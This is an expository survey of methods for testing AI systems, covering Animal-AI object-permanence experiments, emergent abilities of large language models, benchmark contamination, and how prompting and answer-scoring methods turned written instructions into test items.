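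One experiment tested how a network called UNREAL finds a target among other objects. People find an object of a unique colour equally fast however many other objects there are, but each extra object slows them down when only the target's combination of features is unique. UNREAL was almost always right, as people were, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them, but its response time did not depend on the number of objects in either case.

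Leibo and colleagues had noticed that UNREAL learned faster about large objects than small ones, and they suspected that this could lead it to make poor choices. In another experiment, they offered it a target with a reward of 2 and a lure with a reward of 1. When the two were the same size, UNREAL usually learned to choose the target, but when the lure was larger, it tended to settle for the lure. The researchers then gave UNREAL pictures with more detail in the centre, where the important objects often were, and its scores improved on all eight levels of a laser-tag game.

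*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (bsuite), from 2019, took a more abstract approach. Beyret and colleagues describe it as a series of deliberately simple, easily scaled tasks, each meant to measure a core capability. In their own environment, Animal-AI, a network has to see and move around before it can show any other ability. This makes the tasks more like experiments on animals, but it also gives the network more ways to fail.

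### Three cups and a hidden reward

Animal-AI is a small fenced arena with simulated gravity and friction, in which researchers place walls, ramps and boxes, along with balls that stand for food. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to test for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight.

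In one task, the player watches a ball drop into one of three large cups and must then climb the right ramp to get it. The player can't climb back out of a cup, so it has only one choice. Opaque walls hide the ball once it has fallen. In a control version, the walls are transparent or missing, so the player can do the task without remembering where the ball fell. A second task uses a row of holes in the floor, deep in the test version and shallow in the control.

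The researchers trained ten networks, five with each of two learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3. They also wrote several programs that move at random and one that approaches any food it sees and steers around walls but has no memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed. The two networks in the table had trained only on basic tasks, such as going around a wall, so both the tests and the controls were new to them.

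| Player | Cups, ball visible | Cups, ball hidden | Holes, ball visible | Holes, ball hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 12.5% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Written rules, no memory | 41.8% | 11.5% | 58.0% | 3.9% |
| PPO | 5.4% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 44.2% | 3.7% |

The networks did just as badly when the ball was in plain view as when a cup hid it. Each of the ten passed fewer than 7% of the plain-view controls, which is worse than moving at random, although some had trained on them. Something other than a failure to remember hidden objects must have contributed, so the hidden-ball tests alone don't show that the networks lacked object permanence.

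The tests with holes provide better evidence. Dreamer-v3 got the visible ball 44% of the time and the hidden one only 4% of the time, much like the program with no memory. It probably did not keep track of the ball, although it may instead never have learned that a ball it could not see was worth searching for.

A player could also pass the cup task without object permanence by going to the last place it saw the ball. Voudouris and colleagues therefore included a third task where this strategy fails, because the ball rolls to one side and the lights go out before it disappears. A player can often pass this task by going behind the largest wall, but that doesn't work in the cup task, where the three cups are identical. Only success on both kinds of task is good evidence of object permanence.

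Thirty children aged four to seven passed 74% of all the tasks they played, and they were the only players to do well with the hidden cups. Voudouris and colleagues found no robust object permanence in any of the networks. In an earlier competition, 60 teams spent four months training networks for 900 tasks that the organisers kept secret, and the best score on the object-permanence tasks was only 26% (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*). These figures describe reward-trained networks of that period and are weak evidence about later systems of other kinds.

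### What the missing instruction cost

The children watched a short video that asked them to help Farmer John collect apples and avoid lava. They then played 11 practice tasks, which they could repeat. The networks trained for between 2 million and 10 million steps and still did not reliably learn the game. The Dreamer-v3 network trained only on basic tasks passed 80% of those tasks, but the four that went on to train on other tasks passed only 9% to 18% of them. The additional training had apparently made them lose some of what they had learned.

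Whether an ability appeared at all could also depend on training. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, gave networks a task modelled on experiments in which rats press a lever for food. The network had to press a button and then collect the reward that appeared. Without preparation, a PPO network never learned to press the button. When it began training right in front of the button and was moved farther away in stages, it solved some versions of the task, but not significantly more than an agent moving at random. Dreamer-v3 learned the task either way but did better with the staged training.

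Failures in Psychlab are ambiguous for the same reason. UNREAL performed at chance when it had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, even when the motion was easy to see. It might have been unable to combine information over time, as Leibo and colleagues suspected after it failed two other tests. But they also noted that macaques had learned the task in four stages, starting with looking at a point, and UNREAL had no such preparation. A verbal instruction would not guarantee understanding either, but the researcher could reword it and try again within minutes.

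More training may not remove the ambiguity, because it may teach the answer along with the task. Monkeys often practise for months on experiments that people complete in an hour, so they may rely on habits that people have no time to form. Beyret and colleagues trained one network on mazes of a single type and another on scattered walls. The first solved 99% of new mazes of its own type but only 41% of circular ones, while the second solved 64% and 39%, so the first network's advantage almost disappeared in the unfamiliar maze. Beyret and colleagues also warn that if two networks differ in both learning method and training tasks, their scores cannot show which of these caused the difference in performance.

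Researchers also had to build the test environment. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used 4,202 tasks, most of them variations and controls. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) shows why so many are useful, using artificial players of known ability. Some are "fraudsters" that appear to have object permanence but do not, while others have it but fail because of some unrelated weakness. A single score could easily confuse the two, which is the old problem of separating performance from competence.

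### What there was to replace

There is little sign that ethological observation was ever the usual way to study AI, so prompts probably did not replace it in that role. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues described the combination of fields they wanted as "nascent" and said it had happened largely ad hoc. As advocates, they had some reason to exaggerate how new it was, but Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that they had labelled a field more than invented one. Their review cites earlier observational studies of Amazon's pricing algorithms and of the bots that edit Wikipedia, so such work already existed, though it was scattered.

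The ethological approach had still not become routine by 2024. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) were still introducing Tinbergen's four questions to AI researchers as possibly relevant to them. Rahwan's project continues, and its website, *Machine Behavior*, lists papers from 2026 on the use of language models in behavioural science. The approach looks more like a research programme with a following than a standard method that researchers abandoned.

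Psychlab and Animal-AI are closer to what prompts replaced, but their methods came from controlled experiments rather than from ethology. With a language model, a researcher can state the task in a sentence instead of teaching it through millions of rewarded steps. This makes experiments much easier to run, but they still need controls like the transparent cups. Animal-AI isn't obsolete either, since researchers have also used it to test language models that accept images.

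Prompting cannot replace other parts of the ethological programme. Most trading and recommendation programs cannot answer questions in words. Even when a system can, asking it about a market does not reproduce the other programs, the human traders or the effects that build up over months. Researchers have to watch the system at work to study these, as they have begun to do with agents built on language models.

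## Abilities that nobody designed or listed

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could translate, add three-digit numbers and write simple programs. Its developers had trained it to predict the next token of text, not specifically to do any of these tasks, so researchers could no longer tell from the training goal what the system could do.

### Picking up a task from the prompt

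Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 through in-context learning, with no fine-tuning. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random symbols or spaces between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It recovered 8% of the words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seemed to learn the task from the prompt, since the training text was unlikely to contain anything so artificial, though they could not confirm this.

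Nobody programmed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. It probably gained this ability because ordinary text often repeats a pattern, as a vocabulary list does, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts the next entry better. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites later research that traced in-context learning to features of the training data, such as words that appear in clusters instead of being spread evenly.

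GPT-3's in-context learning was not a complete surprise, however. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-2, had shown a weak form of it, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 partly to see whether a larger model would do it better, though they did not train the model for that ability.

Translation was closer to an accident. GPT-2's developers filtered its training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French got through, and the model could translate a little between French and English. For GPT-3 they let in more text in other languages, which made up 7% of the words in its training text. With 64 example translations in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French into English on a measure of overlap with human translations. The best specially trained system that Brown and colleagues could find scored 35.0, although they suspected that better ones existed. From English into Romanian, GPT-3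 scored only 21.0, against 38.5 for the best specially trained system they found.

GPT-3's other abilities were just as uneven. It correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, while the average applicant got 57%. Yet it could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word. It scored 49.4% on judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would give 50%. It also did little better than chance on a difficult set of sentence pairs that tested entailment, the task researchers had trained BERT to do.

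Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the examples in a prompt taught GPT-3 a new task or helped it recognise one it had already learned. They thought the answer depended on the task. GPT-3 must have learned French from its training text, because a page of examples is not enough to teach a language, but it probably learned from the prompt how to unscramble words.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

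Developers can predict fairly accurately how well a larger model will predict text. Its average error per token, or loss, tends to follow a power law, L(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a constant and α is negative. If α were −0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in N would reduce the loss by about 21%.

This does not tell them which tasks the model will be able to do, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the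 version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a particular day than for a whole season. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can get much better at them while the average barely changes. But OpenAI had trained no version of GPT-3 with between 13 and 175 billion weights, so these results cannot show how suddenly the ability appeared between those sizes.

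Ganguli and colleagues also argue that an ability can remain unknown until somebody happens to give the model an input that requires it. Even the developers may not know most of what a finished model can do. In a small experiment, the researchers found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did this better. People rarely used language models for this purpose, so there had been little reason to check.

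Their other example is AI Dungeon, a video game that used GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities. People already knew about many of these abilities, so the players may not have discovered anything new about the model. The example is better evidence that a developer who tests a product only for its intended use can miss most of what it can do.

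### Whether the metric creates the jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. Examples include answering questions in Persian and recovering a word from its scrambled letters. The paper also counts some prompting techniques as emergent. For instance, getting a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers only once it had about 100 billion weights.

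The size at which an ability appears depends on the model. Three-digit arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights, but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. An ability that the largest available model lacks may still be possible with its design. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that this might be because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later beat chance on the same test with 540 billion weights.

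In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to four imaginary models, each ten times larger than the one before, on sums with four-digit answers.

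| Relative size | Each digit right | Average digits right, out of 4 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 3.6 | 66% |

From each model to the next, accuracy per digit rises by the same 20 percentage points, but the share of completely correct answers rises by about 5, then 18, then 42 points. A short test would exaggerate the effect. On 100 sums, the smallest model would have about a 44% chance of getting none right and so appearing unable to add.

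The same formula makes GPT-3's results look less dramatic. If all the answers had four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. This is only a rough illustration, because mistakes in neighbouring digits are not really independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens they would have to change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more test items, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced jumps on purpose. For example, a network that gradually got better at recognising handwritten characters seemed to improve suddenly when they gave it credit only for getting a whole series right.

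"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the reported jumps in performance between smaller and larger models appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This suggests that the scoring methods helped produce the jumps, but the strength of the evidence depends partly on how many tasks used those methods.

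Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, which also appeared on tasks with only a few possible answers, where partial credit was not an issue. But choosing the most probable option also involves a threshold. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

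Other researchers told Quanta Magazine that this did not settle the matter (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*). Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, so a jump in correct answers is a real change for anyone using the model. Tianshi Li pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would show a jump, or when.

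Their way of identifying jumps is also open to question. It divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergent, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

Some jumps also remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares versions of models saved during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, performance began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add and tested them on longer numbers. The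 scores of models that differed only in their random seed fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. A jump between two model sizes could therefore be partly due to chance, which also made some copies of BERT better at grammar than others.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were illusory, not that such abilities were impossible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds up under different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data.

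For testing, it matters less that these abilities appeared suddenly than that nobody had listed them in advance. According to Quanta Magazine, no one disputes that large models can do tasks nobody trained them to do. Partial credit can help developers forecast progress on addition, but only if they have already thought to test it. Wei similarly notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the trainer does not specify these abilities and that nobody has tested every possible task.

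Large language models may have fewer separate abilities than the long lists suggest. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes these abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Even if this is right, testers would still have to find out which tasks that combination can handle.

### A test set without a training task

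When researchers used BERT to judge entailment, that task determined what they tested. The equivalent test for a language model, predicting text it had not seen, would measure only its loss. Hagendorff and colleagues observe that the most interesting tests of these models use tasks other than the one they were trained on.

Researchers therefore began to write collections of tasks purely for testing, such as BIG-Bench, which had about 450 contributors. Such a collection can reveal abilities that a model's developers did not know about, but only on tasks that a contributor thought of. Its results also go out of date as new models appear. In 2022, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues saw those tasks as prime candidates for the next emergent abilities. Testers therefore had reason to repeat old tests on new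 models, including tests that every earlier model had failed.

### When the test is already in the training data

Researchers could keep the HANS sentences out of BERT's training data because they knew what was in that data and could generate new sentences. This is much harder when developers collect training text from much of the web, which also contains many of the tests.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove the tests from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the items without such a match. In a quarter of the benchmarks, this flagged more than half of the items as potentially contaminated, but most scores hardly changed when they left out the flagged items.

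The results for individual tests are difficult to interpret. The check flagged over 90% of the items in three reading tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage and not the questions and answers. In a test of everyday physical knowledge, it flagged 29% of items, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the rest. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the flagged items may simply have been easier, since a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The training text also contained 132 of a well-known set of 273 pronoun puzzles, though in a different format, and GPT-3's score fell by 2.6% when the researchers excluded flagged items. They dropped several other tests because almost all of the material was in the training text.

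"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions used to test the model, which found only 17 of them. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which would be odd if it were looking up answers in a memorised table. Both findings suggest that it was calculating, although the search covered only two ways of writing each sum.

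The researchers acknowledged that the method has limits. If the remaining items happened to be easier, this could cancel out the effect of memorisation and make a contaminated test look clean. A search for identical runs of words would also miss paraphrased or translated items.

Another solution is to write the test from scratch. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* because their model had trained on much of the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. More than ten public collections there already held solutions to problems from one programming contest, and an existing benchmark used some of those problems. Writing a test by hand protects it only until it is published, since later models may train on it. Researchers can then write new variants of the items.

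Contamination affects psychological tests as well as benchmarks. Early language models often made the same reasoning errors as people in classic experiments, but later models largely do not. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the models may have become better at reasoning, and that the experiments may have leaked into the training data.

### Looking for behaviours

If nobody has a list of a model's abilities, testers have to look for them as well as measure them. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue that researchers should look for behaviours, which they define as rules that predict some feature of a model's output from its input. One such rule might predict which prompts will cause a model to get stuck repeating itself.

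In their notation, a model M turns an input X and some random choices R into an output, and the behaviour B predicts a feature of this output from X alone. The more the prediction reduces uncertainty about the output, the more it explains:

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a model gets stuck on half of all prompts and the rule always predicts which ones, the rule provides one bit of information. A perfect copy of a model that makes no random choices would predict everything the model does, but it would be no easier to understand. Holtzman and colleagues therefore prefer rules that are simple as well as informative.

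Some researchers argue that benchmarks rarely reveal new behaviours. Their main example comes from GPT-2. People on the internet often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary, and adding it to the end of an article makes GPT-2 write one. Researchers could have fine-tuned GPT-2 for any number of benchmarks without learning this from the scores. They discovered it by examining the text GPT-2 produced, and only then tested it on benchmarks.

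A benchmark can also miss a behaviour that contributes directly to the score. To summarise a news story, a model has to copy unfamiliar names from it, but a summarisation score would not show whether the model was copying. In 2017 some researchers gave a network a special mechanism for copying. Transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, turned out to copy without one, as a side effect of a design meant to make training more efficient.

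Holtzman and colleagues may underestimate what researchers can find with a broad benchmark. BIG-Bench revealed that some models could answer questions in Persian, and Holtzman and colleagues accept that surprising differences between scores can help researchers decide where to look. But a score shows only whether a model does well on a task that somebody chose, not what else the model does or which rule would predict that behavior.

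Reading a model's output without a fixed question in mind resembles the way ethologists observe animals. Models are easier to study in some respects, because a researcher can save a model, repeat an experiment exactly and change one word of the input. Prompts made controlled experiments easier, but researchers still needed something like observation to decide which ones to run.

### Abilities that developers now train for

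Nobody planned GPT-3's ability to program, but by 2021 programming had become a training goal with its own benchmark. After finding that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models of the same family on 159 gigabytes of code to make Codex. On their benchmark of 164 handwritten problems, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8%. Further training on selected functions raised this to 37.7%.

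The choice of training text can have a similar effect. GPT-J, a smaller model from another group, solved 11.4% of the problems without fine-tuning for code. About 8% of its training text came from GitHub, so its developers had not left its programming ability entirely to chance, though they had not trained it only to program.

Developers in 2025 and 2026 train their models directly for mathematics, coding and tool use. Testers therefore know which skills the developers were aiming for, as they did with BERT, and mostly need to find out how the model performs them. For example, nobody designed the two-path method that Claude used for addition.

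Even a deliberately trained ability may not have a single level that a test can measure. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be correct. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have measured Codex's reliability correctly but underestimated the range of problems it could solve.

Direct training also has effects beyond its target. Wei and colleagues describe how developers fine-tuned models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. The models could then follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture. In one study, this training improved models with about 100 billion weights but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. People find some side effects and gaps, such as the mistake about 9.11 and 9.9, only by testing for them.

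Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives a reason to think that the list of possible abilities is at least finite. A model trained to predict human writing acquires skills because they help it predict. For example, working out what a character in a story wants and knows helps it predict what the character will say. Nolfi therefore expects such a model to develop only abilities that the people who wrote the text had, although it might be better at them. He contrasts this with learning by trial and error, as in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and was not limited to strategies that people already used. Developers now use trial and error to train language models too, rewarding them for correct proofs or working code, so testers can no longer assume that a list of human abilities would cover everything a model might learn.

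## How a written instruction became a test item

Before researchers could look for abilities that nobody had listed, they needed a way to give a model a new task without building or training anything for it. They developed one gradually, mostly between 2018 and 2022, by specifying the task in the model's input text instead of in the network's structure.

One sentence pair from HANS illustrates each step. The premise is "The doctor near the actor danced", and the hypothesis is "The actor danced". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, but a system that treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed will get this pair wrong.

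### A layer for each task

When McCoy and colleagues gave such pairs to BERT, it turned the two sentences into a list of numbers, h. A last layer added for this task then turned h into a probability for each permitted answer k:

P(k) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Each answer has its own row of weights, wₖ, and a constant, bₖ. The rows start with random values and mean nothing until the network has trained on labelled pairs. To classify film reviews instead, the researchers would have needed a new last layer and new labelled examples.

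*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that performs a single task as estimating p(output | input). A system that can perform different tasks on the same input has to estimate p(output | input, task). Designers had often specified the task through the network's structure, for example with separate components for each task.

A language model's last layer works the same way, but it has a row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Training on text has already given the rows for "yes" and "no" useful values, so the model needs no new layer if a researcher can get it to answer in words.

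### Ten tasks written as questions

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) rewrote ten existing datasets so that every example had a context, a question and an answer. The tasks included translating, summarising and judging sentence pairs. In this format, the context for the HANS pair would be the premise, and the question would be "Hypothesis: The actor danced. Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" A single network did all ten tasks, with no part reserved for any one of them.

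The network wrote its answer word by word. Its probability for each word w was a mixture:

p(w) = γ·p_v(w) + (1 − γ)·[λ·p_c(w) + (1 − λ)·p_q(w)]

Here p_v covers a fixed vocabulary, p_c the words in the context, and p_q the words in the question. The network recalculated the mixing weights γ and λ for each word, so it could answer an entailment question by copying "neutral" from the question.

McCann and colleagues still trained the network on labelled examples of every task, including the sentence pairs that BERT trained on. Every entailment question listed the same three options, so the network may have used those words only to identify the task. A dataset about relations, such as who illustrated a book, better tested whether the network used the question, because its test relations did not appear in the training examples. Training on all ten tasks together raised the score on this dataset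 from 15.6 to 34.7 out of 100, but lowered the scores for sentence pairs from 72.8 to 69.2 and for translation from 25.5 to 13.7.

### Facts with a word missing

A model that has only learned to predict text can take a test without labelled examples if the test looks like text. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues presented LAMA, a set of facts written as statements with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". For most types of fact, they wrote one template by hand. Each model ranked about 21,000 tokens as candidates for the blank and passed if it put the right one first. This format suited BERT, which had learned mainly by filling in hidden words.

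The larger version of BERT was right on 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata. For relations with a single answer in each direction, such as countries and their capitals, it was right on 74.5%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% overall.

Some templates worked better than others, so Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. But a right answer may not reflect knowledge either, since, as they acknowledged, BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two ways to check. One adds a negation to the statement, and the other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". If a model completes "Birds can" and "Birds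 cannot" with the same word, its right answer to one of them is poor evidence that it knows what birds can do. The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, gives an idea of the results.

LAMA also marked some reasonable answers wrong. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT gave "dogs" a probability of about 74% and the expected answer, "dog", about 9%. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it gave "Labour" a higher probability than the official spelling, "Labor". LAMA left out facts whose answers were longer than one token, because scoring them would have required several further choices that could obscure the knowledge it was meant to measure.

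### Cues and examples

Radford and colleagues argued that web pages already contain many tasks together with their solutions, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation. A model that works out which task is under way can predict the next words better. The task, input and answer can be written as one sequence, for example "translate to french", then an English text, then a French one. A model that predicted every part of such sequences as well as possible would therefore predict the answers as well as possible too. No real model predicts that well, so the researchers had to test how much GPT-2 had learned.

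OpenAI's researchers usually prompted GPT-2 by arranging text so that the answer would naturally come next, rather than by telling it what to do as they would tell a person. They put "A:" after a passage and some questions about it, and for translation they gave several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence". When they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human ones, against 15.0 without the cue, but three sentences chosen at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2 also answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, called tests without any task-specific training "zero-shot".

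Results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, show that a prompt may have to convey that the word must end the sentence. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and most of its mistakes were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Radford and colleagues added a filter that excluded many such words, which raised the score to 63.2%. Brown and colleagues conveyed the requirement to GPT-3 by putting completed fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt. Its score rose from 76.2% without examples to 86.4% with several, but fell to 72.5% with only one.

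Brown and colleagues distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which add one example, and few-shot prompts, which add several. Few-shot prompts usually had between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window. HANS had some influence on the choice to prompt models instead of fine-tuning them, since Brown and colleagues cited it as evidence that models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may generalise poorly. A few examples in a prompt give a model less opportunity to learn a shortcut peculiar to the dataset, though it may already have learned shortcuts that work across much of the web.

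### An exam with no training set

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects designed for models that would not train on it. Students collected its 15,908 questions from sources such as practice papers for medical and graduate-school exams. The researchers set aside only five questions per subject as examples for the prompt. For everything else, a model had to rely on its earlier training, much as a person might sit an exam relying on general reading.

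Every prompt began with a statement that multiple-choice questions about the subject would follow. After that, it contained any examples, the question with its four lettered options, and "Answer:". The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer. They chose this format partly because written answers were hard to grade and had no standard metric. In the same format, the HANS pair would become "Does 'The doctor near the actor danced' imply that the actor danced? (A) Yes (B) Not necessarily. Answer:".

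On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none. Guessing would give 25%. People recruited online averaged 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90%. UnifiedQA, with about a sixteenth as many weights as GPT-3, scored 48.9%. Its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, though not on MMLU, and this apparently made up for its much smaller size.

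### From continuing a text to following an instruction

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question by writing another question, because questions often come in lists. Ending the prompt with "TL;DR:" or "A:" could avoid this by cueing a summary or an answer. The last step was to fine-tune models on mixtures of written instructions, as in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Unlike McCann and colleagues, developers could now start from a model already trained on a huge amount of text.

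OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, on examples, and added reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. With these models, a tester could simply ask whether one sentence implied another, but still had to decide how to score the response.

### Comparing whole sentences

The oldest of the usual scoring methods needs no instruction at all. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence s by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

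P(s) = Π P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), Trinh and Le used the probabilities that language models assign to sentences to solve pronoun puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they replaced "it" first with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and took the more probable sentence as the model's answer. This got 63.7% of 273 puzzles right, against 52.8% for the best earlier method. GPT-2 later got 70.7% with the same approach.

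For the HANS pair, a researcher could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "The doctor near the actor danced, so the actor danced" and "The doctor near the actor danced, so the doctor danced". The two sentences have the same length and differ in one word. But a model might favour "actor" because it was the last noun mentioned. The second sentence is also odd to write because it repeats what the reader already knows, which can make a true statement improbable. The method works best when the correct sentence should also be the more probable one, as with minimal pairs that test grammar.

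### Comparing possible answers

A researcher can instead keep the prompt x fixed and compare the probabilities of several answers. If answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the simplest score is

P(y | x) = Π P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Every extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues therefore usually averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities:

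(1/L) Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Averaging can overcorrect. In "Not necessarily", the second word is easy to predict from the first, so it raises the average largely regardless of the question.

Different wordings of the same answer also compete, as LAMA's "dog" and "dogs" did. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher merely because it is a more common word.

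Their remedy is to divide by the answer's probability after a short, uninformative text d, which is usually just the end of the prompt:

P(y | x) / P(y | d)

This correction measures how much the rest of the prompt raises or lowers the probability of the answer. Brown and colleagues had used a similar one on three datasets after finding that it improved GPT-3's scores on development questions.

The HANS pair shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the prompt gives both sentences and ends with "Does the first sentence imply the second? Answer:", and the possible answers are "Yes" and "Not necessarily". The table adds a second hypothesis, "The doctor danced", which the premise does entail. All the probabilities are invented. Given only the final question, the model assigns 36% to "Yes" and 20% to "Not necessarily". For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and the averaged scores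 appear as probabilities instead of logarithms.

| Scoring method | "The actor danced" (right answer: "Not necessarily") | "The doctor danced" (right answer: "Yes") |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | Yes 30%, Not necessarily 21.6%: **wrong** | Yes 40%, Not necessarily 18%: **right** |
| Average per token | Yes 30%, Not necessarily 46%: **right** | Yes 40%, Not necessarily 42%: **wrong** |
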